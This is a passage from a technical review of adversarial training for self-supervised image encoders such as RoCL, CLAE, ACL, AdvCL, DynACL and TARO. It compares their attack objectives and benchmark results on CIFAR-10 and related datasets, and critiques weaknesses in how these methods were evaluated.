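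RoCL did better than the supervised network against some kinds of perturbation that neither had trained on. When the sum of all pixel changes was limited to 12, RoCL kept 76.17% accuracy and the supervised network 55.74%. Results were mixed when the limit was on the perturbation's overall length. RoCL was behind at 0.25 (66.39% against 72.26%) and ahead at 0.5 (63.82% against 59.26%). Doubling this limit lowered RoCL's accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 13 for the supervised network. RoCL may be more robust to larger perturbations of this type, but PGD may also have been less effective at finding perturbations that RoCL misclassifies.

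Running the main test for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered RoCL's score only from 40.27% to 39.74%. A different attack might still lower it further, and later researchers have evaluated RoCL with AutoAttack, a stricter test.

### Does the reference have to be a second view?

RoCL's attack moves $t(x)$ away from another random view. Kim and colleagues also trained an encoder with the unaugmented image as the reference. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 40.27% with the second view and 36.6% with the original image. At the larger budget, the original image did better, with 11.78% against 9.55%. They concluded that any reference with the same identity works.

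Other training choices shift the score by similar amounts. In the appendix, robust accuracy ranges from 35.12% to 38.05% as $\lambda$ varies between 1/16 and 1/512. Those encoders trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. The main model had the same $\lambda$ and batch size as the best of them but trained for 1,000 epochs and scored 40.27%, so longer training seems to add about two points. A 3.7-point difference that changes sign at another budget is weak evidence for the second view when each setting has only one reported figure and no spread over repeated runs.

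A more direct comparison uses the attacked view's own clean copy, $t(x)$, as the reference. The negatives give this attack its starting gradient. Kim and colleagues varied the reference in the attack and, separately, the view that the small $\lambda$ term pulls the attacked view towards. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy came out as follows:

| Reference in the attack | $\lambda$ term pulls towards $t'(x)$ | $\lambda$ term pulls towards $t(x)$ |
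|---|---|---|
| Second view, $t'(x)$ | 36.71% | 29.97% |
| Own clean copy, $t(x)$ | 34.93% | 30.99% |

Changing the reference in the attack shifts the result by less than two points, and whether it rises or falls depends on the other setting. On CIFAR-100 the difference is at most 0.6 points. So for training, the second view adds little to an attack that already has negatives.

The second view matters more in the training loss, where using $t(x)$ instead of $t'(x)$ lowers scores on CIFAR-10 by about four to seven points. One plausible reason is that the main loss already pulls the attacked view towards $t(x)$, so a second pull towards it adds nothing new, while a pull towards $t'(x)$ trains the encoder to ignore the augmentation and the perturbation together. The size of the effect is still surprising for such a lightly weighted term, and Kim and colleagues don't explain it.

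### Do the negatives matter?

The other ablation keeps the second view and changes the loss that the attack maximises. Only one of the four losses, the contrastive loss, uses negatives.

| Loss maximised by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Mean squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
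| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

At 8/255, the contrastive loss scores 0.15 points higher than mean squared error, a difference far too small to be meaningful given how much the score varies with $\lambda$. Mean squared error also leaves clean accuracy 4.6 points higher, so a user who cares about both clean and robust accuracy might well prefer it. An attack without negatives can therefore be just as good to train on, and the negatives can't be the main reason RoCL works.

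They do seem to help when the attack measures similarity by cosine. The contrastive loss is built from cosine similarities, and it produces an encoder with 31 points more robust accuracy than cosine similarity alone. Yet the gap between cosine similarity and mean squared error is almost as large, and negatives play no part in it. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v),$$

so increasing the squared distance and lowering the cosine similarity are the same goal. PGD only uses the sign of the gradient, which would also be the same. If Kim and colleagues had scaled the features to length 1 before computing the mean squared error, the two attacks would have been identical. The features presumably kept their original lengths, unless something else went wrong in the cosine run.

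That makes the result harder to explain, because a change of length may not affect a head's prediction, yet the attack that could change the length trained a far better encoder than the one that could only change the direction. The attack works on the projector's output, so a change of length there may correspond to a change of direction in the features the head receives. Another possibility is that perturbations that waste some of their budget against a fixed network are still useful for training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it only evaluates the finished encoders.

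Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closer to measuring attack strength in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 4/255 and changed the attack's loss one piece at a time. Without an attack, the classifier was right 78.51% of the time. A contrastive attack with SimCLR's augmentations and a projector lowered this only to 70.31%. Removing just the projector or just the augmentations made almost no difference (71.09% and 70.21%), but removing both lowered accuracy to 59.76%. Either one alone was apparently enough to weaken the attack.

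Li and colleagues then replaced the contrastive loss with the squared distance between the clean and attacked features, and accuracy fell to 33.20%. This was the strongest label-free attack they tried, and it used no second view, negatives or projector. Dropping the negatives may not fully explain the improvement, since the contrastive loss normally compares only the features' directions, while the squared distance also depends on their lengths. An attack that used the correct label was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 0.78%.

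Squared distance and the contrastive loss were about equally good for training an encoder, but squared distance did considerably more damage to a fixed classifier. The two experiments used different networks, budgets and reference images, so this comparison is rough.

### Do the perturbations fool another network?

Kim and colleagues ran one test that does measure strength. They had reported that RoCL resisted perturbations computed on supervised networks, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked how well supervised networks resisted perturbations computed on RoCL. If they resisted them too, the original result might only show that the two kinds of network learn different features.

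Kim's team therefore computed perturbations on RoCL and applied them to a network with supervised adversarial training. At 8/255, that network had just under 70% accuracy on PGD examples made with labels and 47.25% on instance-wise examples, which are made without them. The label-free attack thus appears much stronger. The accuracy it leaves is close to the 44.50% that remains when PGD attacks the supervised network directly, using its weights and the correct labels.

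That would be remarkable for an attack with access to neither the target network nor the classes. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, whose contrastive attack lowered a classifier's accuracy by only eight points when they used the augmentations and projector. They also found that labelled attacks transfer poorly between contrastive and supervised networks, even when both have the same architecture.

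Doubling the budget left accuracy at 47.42%, slightly higher than before. This result is more suspicious, because a larger budget should allow more damage, and it does in the other transfer tests by Kim and colleagues. Perturbations computed on the supervised network left RoCL with 66.76% accuracy at the smaller budget and 41.97% at the larger one. When perturbations were transferred between the supervised network and TRADES, doubling the budget lowered accuracy by 14 points in one direction and 19 in the other.

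The number of steps could explain part of this. Seven steps of 0.007, the schedule used in training, can't move a pixel by more than 0.049, so the attack couldn't use all of the doubled budget. But 0.049 is still more than 50% larger than the original limit of 0.0314, so the attack should have done some extra damage. It might also have reached a point where larger perturbations raise the contrastive loss without changing any more class predictions.

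A simpler explanation is that the augmentation caused many of the errors. In training, the instance-wise attack starts from $t(x)$, which may be a crop of as little as 8% of the image, enlarged to full size. The program also shifts the colours 80% of the time and turns the image grey 20% of the time. If the transfer test reused this procedure, the supervised network had to classify small, discoloured fragments, and it would have made many mistakes even without a perturbation. Labelled PGD normally starts from the plain image. Errors from the augmentation would therefore explain both the gap of more than 20 points between the attacks and the lack of any effect from the larger budget.

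In the appendix, Kim and colleagues list the augmentations used for training and the budgets used for testing, but don't specify whether the inputs in the transfer test were augmented. Their code instructions confirm that training uses seven steps and the other view as the reference. The instructions include commands for training an encoder and testing it with a linear head, but none for the transfer test.

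The transfer test lacks a control in which the supervised network receives the same inputs with the perturbation set to zero. If accuracy went back up to around 80%, that would indicate that the instance-wise attack caused the drop. If it stayed near 47%, the perturbation would have contributed almost nothing. Without that figure, the test can't show that RoCL's attack is stronger than a labelled one, or even that its perturbations transfer.

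## Attacking a whole batch, and attacking both views

RoCL attacks each image separately and treats the other images in the batch as fixed. Ho and Vasconcelos instead perturb all the images at once to maximise the contrastive loss summed over the batch. They designed their method, CLAE (Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples), to improve accuracy on clean images by providing harder training examples, rather than to make encoders robust.

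### Every image as its own class

For a linear head without bias terms, the cross-entropy loss on features $h$ with correct class $y$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(w_y^\top h)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^\top h)}.$$

Now take a batch of $B$ images with two views each, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the representations of the two views of image $i$. Ho and Vasconcelos write the contrastive loss for image $i$ as

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(v_i^\top u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(v_k^\top u_i/\tau)}.$$

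This is the classification loss with $h=u_i$, $w_k=v_k/\tau$ and $y=i$. Each image is its own class, and the representations $v_k$ act as the classifier's weights.

An attack with labels changes the features $h$ but not the weights, whereas CLAE changes the weights. Since the weight $v_k$ appears in the denominator of every image's loss, perturbing image $k$ can raise the loss of the whole batch.

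Attacking one image can raise another image's loss more than its own. In a small invented example, three images have representations of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 0°, 60° and 180°. Each image's weight vector starts out equal to its representation, and the temperature is 0.5, which gives losses of 0.327, 0.349 and 0.066. If the attack turns the first image's weight vector by 10° towards the second image, the first image's loss rises by only 0.009, the second's rises by 0.082, and the third's barely changes.

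Ho and Vasconcelos first considered searching for the pair of augmentations that makes the loss largest. That search is hard to do efficiently, so they replace one view with a perturbed copy of the other. If $x_i$ now stands for an augmented view of image $i$, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|,\dots,\|\delta_B\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell_i,\qquad u_i=f(x_i),\quad v_k=f(x_k+\delta_k).$$

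They solve this with a single FGSM step for every image:

$$x_k^{adv}=x_k+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_k}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell_i\Big).$$

One backward pass computes the gradients for the whole batch. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call such attacks batch-wise because the loss takes the whole batch as input.

### Where the step leads

CLAE compares each view with its own clean copy, so strictly speaking it isn't a two-view attack, and with representations of length 1 only the negatives steer its first step. Ho and Vasconcelos don't work out where the negatives lead, but it follows from their formula. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the loss assigns to matching image $i$ with image $k$. Before the attack $v_k=u_k$, and the gradient with respect to $v_k$ is

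$$\nabla_{v_k}\sum_i\ell_i=\frac1\tau\Big(\sum_{i\ne k}p_{ik}\,u_i-(1-p_{kk})\,u_k\Big).$$

The last term, from the positive pair, drops out because it could only change the vector's length. Each image moves towards a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on the images that the network already distinguishes least well from it.

### A weak attack

This attack raised both the contrastive loss and a downstream head's classification loss more than random noise of the same size did. But it lowered the head's accuracy by only 20%, and Ho and Vasconcelos describe it as much weaker than attacks that use labels.

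They attribute this to the changing weights. A trained classifier's weights are fixed, but CLAE's "weights" are the other images in the batch, so the same photograph can get a different perturbation in each batch even though the downstream head's boundaries do not change. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by attacking the same images in increasingly large batches. If it is right, the direction of the perturbation should become more stable as the batch grows. It also fits the result from Li and colleagues, whose strongest label-free attack used no negatives.

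Another likely reason is the one that applied to RoCL: the most easily confused images may well belong to the same class.

### What CLAE adds to clean accuracy

During training, CLAE adds the loss on the attacked views to the ordinary contrastive loss on two augmented views, with equal weight by default. Ho and Vasconcelos then trained a linear head on each frozen ResNet18 encoder and measured accuracy on clean images:

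| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 83.27% | 53.79% | 40.11% |
| SimCLR with CLAE, budget 0.03 | 83.32% | 55.52% | 41.62% |
| SimCLR with CLAE, budget 0.07 | 83.13% | 54.96% | 41.46% |

The gains of about 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are several times the reported spread between runs. On CIFAR-10 the gain is 0.05 points and the spread is about 0.2, so there is no evidence of an improvement. The baseline was trained without perturbations, so it is unclear how much random noise would have helped.

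The improvement also carried over to other data. Ho and Vasconcelos trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. CLAE did better on seven and tied on the eighth, although some of the differences were no larger than the spread.

An attack that finds a higher loss doesn't necessarily improve clean accuracy more when used for training. On CIFAR-100, two other one-step attacks did about as well as FGSM, while multi-step PGD, a stronger attack, helped slightly less. All of them still beat plain SimCLR.

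Ho and Vasconcelos also call the method more efficient, because 300 epochs of training with CLAE gave results close to those of 400 epochs without it. But they compare epochs, not computing time, and each CLAE step needs an extra forward and backward pass to make the perturbations. These extra passes probably take more time than the shorter training saves.

### Perturbing both views

Jiang and colleagues developed Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL) to train encoders that resist attack. ACL has three variants. One perturbs a single view, another perturbs both, and the third, Dual Stream, trains on two clean views and perturbed versions of the same two views at once. All three create the perturbations with five steps of PGD on the contrastive loss.

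Jiang and colleagues tested whether the encoder is a good starting point for supervised adversarial training. They added a classification layer and trained the whole network on attacked, labelled CIFAR-10 images for 25 epochs.

| Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% |
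| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, clean and attacked pairs | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Most of the accuracy comes from labelled training, since even random weights reach 49.36% after it. Attacking both views barely raises SimCLR's robust accuracy and lowers its clean accuracy by almost three points. Jiang and colleagues think that training only on the worst case degrades the features. The variant that also includes clean pairs avoids this and has the highest clean and robust accuracy.

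Normalising clean and attacked images separately had a larger effect than the choice of variant. Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages collected during training. These averages differ between clean and attacked images, so Jiang and colleagues keep a separate set of normalisation parameters for each and share all the other weights. CLAE does the same. With a single set, robust accuracy fell from 52.11% to 35.60% when one view was attacked, and from 52.82% to 40.10% for Dual Stream.

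The two sets of parameters also behave like two different encoders. With a linear head trained on clean images, the frozen Dual Stream encoder using the clean parameters scored 91.02% on clean images and 0.20% on attacked ones. With the parameters for attacked images, it scored 79.76% on clean images and 30.31% on attacked ones. Someone who downloads such an encoder and uses the clean parameters therefore loses almost all of its robustness.

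ACL was most useful when labels were scarce. With labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, an existing semi-supervised method reached 30.46% robust accuracy from random weights, while the same kind of training from ACL's weights reached 50.67%. With 10% of the labels, the scores were 50.43% and 51.09%. The semi-supervised method has to predict the missing labels. With 1% of the true labels, its predictions were right 37.67% of the time from random weights and 86.73% from ACL's weights.

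### Attacking the full image

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, object that these methods perturb small, discoloured crops, whereas a real attacker perturbs the full image. Their method, AdvCL, leaves the two augmented views clean and adds the perturbed full image as a third:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(t(x),\,t'(x),\,x+\delta\big),$$

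where $\ell$ is a contrastive loss summed over all pairs of views. The attack pushes the full image away from both of its augmented views.

AdvCL adds a fourth view that contains only the image's fine detail. Fan and colleagues make this view by taking the image's Fourier transform, deleting the low frequencies and transforming the result back. They expected it to help because attackers tend to change high frequencies. The method also trains the network on stand-in labels. An existing encoder turns the training images into features, a clustering algorithm groups the images by those features, and the network learns to predict each image's group while the image is under attack.

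Fan and colleagues varied the views on CIFAR-10 and scored each frozen encoder with a linear head trained on clean images:

| Views used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| One augmented view attacked | 77.07% | 42.12% |
| Both augmented views attacked | 73.12% | 42.48% |
| Both attacked, plus both clean | 74.22% | 43.51% |
| Full image attacked, both augmented views clean | 80.17% | 50.19% |
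| The same, plus the high-frequency view | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Moving the attack to the full image raises robust accuracy by almost seven points. The high-frequency view, which the paper's abstract presents as a main finding, adds 0.26 points, too little to show that it helps robustness. The first two rows also agree with the ACL results. Attacking the second view as well lowers clean accuracy by about four points and brings a negligible gain.

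The stand-in labels raised robust accuracy from 48.89% to 50.45% and clean accuracy from 77.73% to 80.85%. Fan and colleagues made them with an encoder trained on ImageNet, which gives AdvCL access to far more images than RoCL or ACL. They reported that this made little difference, because an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 alone led to 50.10% robust accuracy and 80.34% clean accuracy. But *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* later reported that replacing the ImageNet encoder with one trained on the same data as AdvCL lowered clean accuracy from 80.85% to 73.23%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.57% to 37.46%. The two papers' clean accuracy results conflict unless some other setting differed.

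### What AutoAttack changed

The robust accuracies so far in this section come from PGD, except for the last comparison, which used AutoAttack. Fan and colleagues also ran AutoAttack in 2021, as did *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* in 2023. Both tested a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a linear head trained on clean images.

| Encoder | PGD, 2021 | AutoAttack, 2021 | AutoAttack, 2023 |
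|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.54% | 28.38% | 26.12% |
| ACL | 42.87% | 39.13% | 37.62% |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 50.45% | 42.57% | 42.57% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.40% | 42.22% | 46.23% |

AutoAttack lowers RoCL's score by about eleven points. In the original tests, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered it by only half a point, so the extra steps missed most of the weakness. AutoAttack lowers the supervised network's score by only two points, so PGD had made the label-free methods look better in comparison than they were.

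AdvCL's lead over supervised training shrinks from six points to 0.35 under AutoAttack, and even that lead depends on the supervised baseline. In the 2023 tests, a supervised baseline with carefully tuned settings scored 46.23%, almost four points above AdvCL.

When the whole network is retrained on attacked, labelled images, the starting point matters much less. In this setting, Fan and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 49.77% for AdvCL, 49.27% for ACL, 47.88% for RoCL and 46.19% for the supervised network. In the 2023 tests, however, RoCL scored lower than the supervised network, at 45.02% against 48.96%. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised models with a supervised one. The self-supervised models were generally more robust on ImageNet, and on other datasets when only a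 linear head was trained, but fine-tuning removed much of the difference.

### Why strong augmentation hurts

The remaining gap to supervised training seems to come largely from the augmentations. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* gives two reasons, one of which is that robustness around a heavily distorted crop may not carry over to unaugmented test images. By a statistical measure of distance, SimCLR-style augmentations move the training images about six times as far from the test images as the mild shifts and flips used in supervised adversarial training.

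The other reason is that strong augmentation can make classes impossible to separate. If no pixel differs by more than 16/255 between two images of different classes, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn both into the same image, so no network can be robust on both. Under mild augmentation, CIFAR-10 images of different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in some pixel. Under strong augmentation, the smallest difference between classes is close to zero, partly because some crops are entirely black or white.

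Weak augmentation doesn't solve the problem either, because contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to learn useful features. The paper measures strength on a scale from 0, where only horizontal flips remain, to 1, the usual SimCLR-style settings. ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.62% at strength 1 and 41.79% at 0.5, which was roughly the best constant setting.

DynACL, the paper's proposed method, therefore starts with augmentations at full strength and reduces the strength by 0.05 every 50 epochs over 1,000 epochs of training. The loss also gradually shifts weight from the clean pairs to the attacked pairs. These changes raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.04%, with clean accuracy about two points lower than ACL's. DynACL uses the same contrastive attack as ACL, but changing what it was applied to, and when, brought a larger gain than any of ACL's changes to which views to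 attack.

A second version, DynACL++, clusters the encoder's features and uses the clusters as labels for a brief round of adversarial training. It reached 46.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.23% for supervised training, and the paper presents this as the first time a label-free method had beaten supervised training. However, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each score has a sampling error of about half a point, which is larger than the difference between them. It is safer to conclude that the two were level.

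On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ scored 20.05%, below the supervised network's 23.27%. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, DynACL++ scored 47.21% and the supervised network 29.21%. This matches ACL's tests with 1% of the labels: label-free adversarial training helps most where labelled images are scarce.

### Work since 2025

Some newer work tries to make this training more efficient. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) use 16 crops of each image instead of two, and perturb each crop separately. Their loss has no negatives. One term pulls each crop's representation towards the average of all 16, and a second prevents collapse by keeping the features from becoming redundant. They combine this with "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and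 the perturbation.

Ten epochs of this method took 97 minutes and gave 33.34% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The paper's adversarially trained SimCLR baseline took 934 minutes and scored 16.81%. The time saving is impressive, but the baseline is weak. RoCL, which also builds on SimCLR, scored 40.27% in 2020 under 20 steps of PGD at the same perturbation budget, though with twice as many training epochs.

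In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) train with a contrastive loss on attacked images and report 68.67% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet50, the highest figure in this section. That figure probably overstates the network's robustness, because the same network scores only 55.28% under FGSM. PGD can take many steps where FGSM takes one, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. Since it lowered accuracy less here, it probably failed to find perturbations that would have fooled the network.

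The results for a ResNet34 suggest the same. Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.08 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 61.01% to 58.60%. Fan and colleagues describe such insensitivity to the budget as a typical symptom of obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attacker without making the network robust. AutoAttack would be a good check because it includes a gradient-free attack, but Ghosh and colleagues report only FGSM, PGD and a third gradient-based attack. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

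Other work fine-tunes CLIP, the image and text model, to make it more robust, and an image's caption can replace the second view. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP with a contrastive loss on attacked web images and their captions. In a preliminary test with 100,000 such pairs, a medium-sized CLIP model averaged 33.62% accuracy under AutoAttack across 14 datasets, and 56.07% on clean images. The attack budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

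The captions seem to matter. The same paper reports that the contrastive loss improved neither robustness nor clean accuracy on ImageNet, where images come with class labels instead of captions. But FARE, a method described in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), fine-tunes CLIP under attack without using its text encoder, to avoid the overfitting that occurs when fine-tuning relies on the class names of one dataset.

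## TARO: why pushing views apart can fail without negative pairs

RoCL, CLAE and ACL all train with a contrastive loss, so their attacks can normally move a view towards other images. BYOL uses no negatives, and neither does SimSiam, a simpler related method that passes both views through the same encoder. Both methods only make positive pairs similar, so an attack that reverses this objective can only push the two views apart.

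Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that pushing two views apart without negative pairs produces poor training examples. Any direction away from the other view raises the loss, so the perturbed view ends up at a random position in representation space, which may be far from any boundary between classes. Their remedy, TARO (Targeted Attack Robust Self-Supervised Learning), picks another image and moves the view towards it. They presented TARO at NeurIPS 2023 as *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*.

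### The untargeted attack on BYOL

TARO is meant to improve on an existing attack. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, combined BYOL with adversarial training and called the result BYORL (Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents). They chose BYOL partly because contrastive methods need large batches to supply enough negatives.

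In BYORL, the view $t'(x)$ goes unchanged through BYOL's slowly updated target network and serves as the reference. The attack perturbs the other view on its way into the online network:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(\kappa(t(x)+\delta),\,\gamma(t'(x))\big).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the online encoder with its projector and predictor, and $\gamma$ is the target encoder with its projector. PGD starts from a random point within the budget. Training then updates the online network to raise the same similarity, and the procedure repeats with the two views swapped. The attack uses only the two views, without negative pairs or a target image.

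It worked well as a training method. Gowal and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a strong combination of attacks that included most of AutoAttack. A ResNet-34 of normal width reached 41.30% robust accuracy, and one twice as wide reached 43.24%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images and using a still wider network raised this to 52.75%, or 50.94% when the linear head was trained only on clean images.

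BYORL also needed few labels. Against perturbations with an overall length of at most 128/255, it reached 65.43% accuracy with 500 labelled images and no extra data. The best earlier method without extra data reached 69.24% using all 50,000 labels.

### A direction without a destination

A globe with the reference at the north pole illustrates Kim and colleagues' objection. Lowering the cosine similarity means moving south, and all points at the same latitude have the same loss. BYORL's networks output 256 numbers, so the points with equal loss form a 254-dimensional surface instead of a circle. Some of these points may lie among images of another class, and others may be far from any image.

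Calling the attack's direction "random" is imprecise. The randomly drawn augmentations set the direction of the first step. Later steps depend on what the encoder is most sensitive to, but the objective contains no information about other images.

Kim and colleagues also complain that contrastive attacks weight all pairs alike, which isn't quite right because the gradient gives closer negatives more weight. But with many negatives, even a large difference in weight may not matter. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.7 to the attacked view and the other 510 have a similarity of 0.2. At RoCL's temperature of 0.5, the closest negative supplies only about 0.5% of the total pull, so the attack moves the view towards an average of the batch.

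The paper backs its argument with two theorems about a linear model with one positive and one negative. According to these theorems, untargeted attacks without negatives produce smaller perturbations than either contrastive or targeted attacks. Neither theorem can hold under a per-pixel budget. An attack that moves a linear model's output as far as possible changes at least one pixel by the full budget, so no other attack within that budget can have a larger maximum change.

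The error is in the proofs, which equate the size of the perturbation with the size of the change in the features. The proof for targeted attacks also defines them as maximising the distance to the target, whereas TARO minimises it. The support for TARO therefore comes from its experiments.

### Choosing a target without labels

TARO looks for an image that the encoder finds similar to $x$ and that also seems hard to classify. For the view $t_1(x)$, the candidates are the other images in the batch under the other augmentation. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the encoder's features for the view and for a candidate, and let $p'$ be the predictor's output for the candidate. The score is

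$$S(x,x')=\frac{p'}{\tau}\log\frac{p'}{\tau}+\frac{e}{\|e\|}\cdot\frac{e'}{\|e'\|}.$$

The first term is meant to measure entropy, treating the predictor's outputs as if they were class scores, and the second is cosine similarity. Entropy is high when a probability distribution is spread evenly. Earlier work on supervised adversarial training found that high-entropy images, or images near a decision boundary, were useful for generating attacks.

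The printed formula lacks entropy's minus sign, possibly a misprint. For two outputs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, $\sum p\log p$ is −0.69, while for 0.9 and 0.1 it is −0.33. Picking the highest value would favour the image with the more confident output, the opposite of what the text describes.

The procedure for each batch is as follows:

1. Compute both terms for every candidate. The program sets the similarity between two views of the same image to −1, so that an image is unlikely to become its own target.
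2. Rescale the two terms so that neither dominates, add them, and take the candidate $x'$ with the highest total.
3. Run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, this time raising the similarity to the target:

$$\delta^{i+1}=\Pi\Big(\delta^i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{sim}(t_1(x)+\delta^i,\;t_2(x'))\big)\Big).$$

4. Do the same for $t_2(x)$, and train the encoder to make both attacked views and the clean view $t_1(x)$ agree.

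Here sim is the similarity that SimSiam's training loss increases for a positive pair. The attack never uses the second view of $x$, so TARO replaces the two-view attack instead of refining it. TARO also reintroduces other images to a method designed to learn without them, but only to steer the attack. The extra work adds less than 5% to training time.

For RoCL and ACL, Kim and colleagues keep the pull towards the negatives but replace the push away from the second view with a pull towards the chosen target.

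### Large gains without negatives, small ones with them

Kim and colleagues trained ResNet18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and tested each with a linear head trained on clean images. Both test attacks used the correct labels and a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Attack in training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Untargeted | 72.65% | 16.20% | 0.01% |
| BYOL | TARO | 84.52% | 31.20% | 22.01% |
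| SimSiam | Untargeted | 71.78% | 32.28% | 24.41% |
| SimSiam | TARO | 74.87% | 44.71% | 36.39% |
| RoCL | Original | 78.14% | 42.89% | 27.19% |
| RoCL | TARO | 80.06% | 45.37% | 27.95% |
| ACL | Original | 79.96% | 39.37% | 35.97% |
| ACL | TARO | 78.45% | 39.71% | 35.81% |

For SimSiam, TARO adds 12 points of robust accuracy under both attacks and improves clean accuracy. When the linear head trains on attacked images, the advantage is about eight points, with accuracy under AutoAttack at 39.25% for TARO and 31.44% for the untargeted attack. On CIFAR-100, TARO raises SimSiam's accuracy under PGD from 13.34% to 22.18%. When Kim and colleagues trained the encoder on CIFAR-100 and only the head on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.24% to 25.44%, but clean accuracy fell by about three points.

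The abstract overstates TARO's benefit to contrastive methods when it calls the improvements "less but consistent". Under AutoAttack, TARO raised RoCL's accuracy by 0.76 points and lowered ACL's by 0.16. Both changes are too close to the sampling error to be clear evidence of an effect. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard test, TARO lowered RoCL's accuracy from 76.45% to 72.75%.

### A random target works almost as well

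Kim and colleagues also tried picking the target image at random. These scores are for CIFAR-10 under PGD:

| Target | SimSiam | RoCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.28% | 42.89% |
| Random image from the batch | 42.85% | 43.45% |
| Image with the highest score | 44.71% | 45.37% |

On SimSiam, a randomly chosen target image delivers 85% of the improvement. This is good evidence that a target helps, but it weakens the explanation that random destinations are the problem, because a random target also gives the attack a random destination and so should have achieved little. The target more likely helps because it directs the attack towards a place where the encoder puts real images, nine-tenths of which belong to a different class from $x$. RoCL's negatives already pull its attack towards real images, which would explain why a random target adds only half a point to RoCL.

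The scoring formula contributes just under two points, nearly all of it from the similarity term. SimSiam scored 44.59% with similarity alone. With entropy alone it scored 40.35%, which is worse than picking at random. Entropy did help clean accuracy, which was 78.43% with entropy alone and 72.90% with similarity alone.

As evidence that the score picks confusing targets, Kim and colleagues looked at the images selected for aeroplanes. According to a supervised network's predictions, a third of them were ships or birds, the two classes most easily confused with aeroplanes. Random selection would have given about a fifth, so the bias towards these classes is real but moderate.

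### Was the untargeted attack given a fair test?

TARO's largest gain in Kim and colleagues' results is on BYOL, but the size of that gain depends on a weak baseline. With a linear head trained on attacked images, their untargeted BYOL encoder scored 4.49% under AutoAttack, and TARO raised this to 29.91%. Gowal and colleagues had reported more than 40% for BYORL, which also used an untargeted attack.

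Gowal and colleagues published no official code, so Kim and colleagues wrote their own implementation. They attribute the difference to BYORL's larger network and its 40 attack steps, compared with their ten. But Gowal and colleagues had also trained with fewer steps:

| PGD steps in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 1.05% | 37.88% | 42.58% | 43.41% |
| Clean accuracy | 85.26% | 81.44% | 80.29% | 79.60% |

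Ten steps were enough to reach 37.88%, a figure that Kim and colleagues quote, so the number of steps can't explain a score of 4.49%. Network size may explain some of the difference, since Gowal and colleagues used a double-width ResNet-34, but their score fell by only two points at normal width. Some other detail of the reimplementation, such as the step size, optimiser or learning rate, probably matters more. Even with TARO, the BYOL encoder scored eight points lower than BYORL did with ten untargeted steps.

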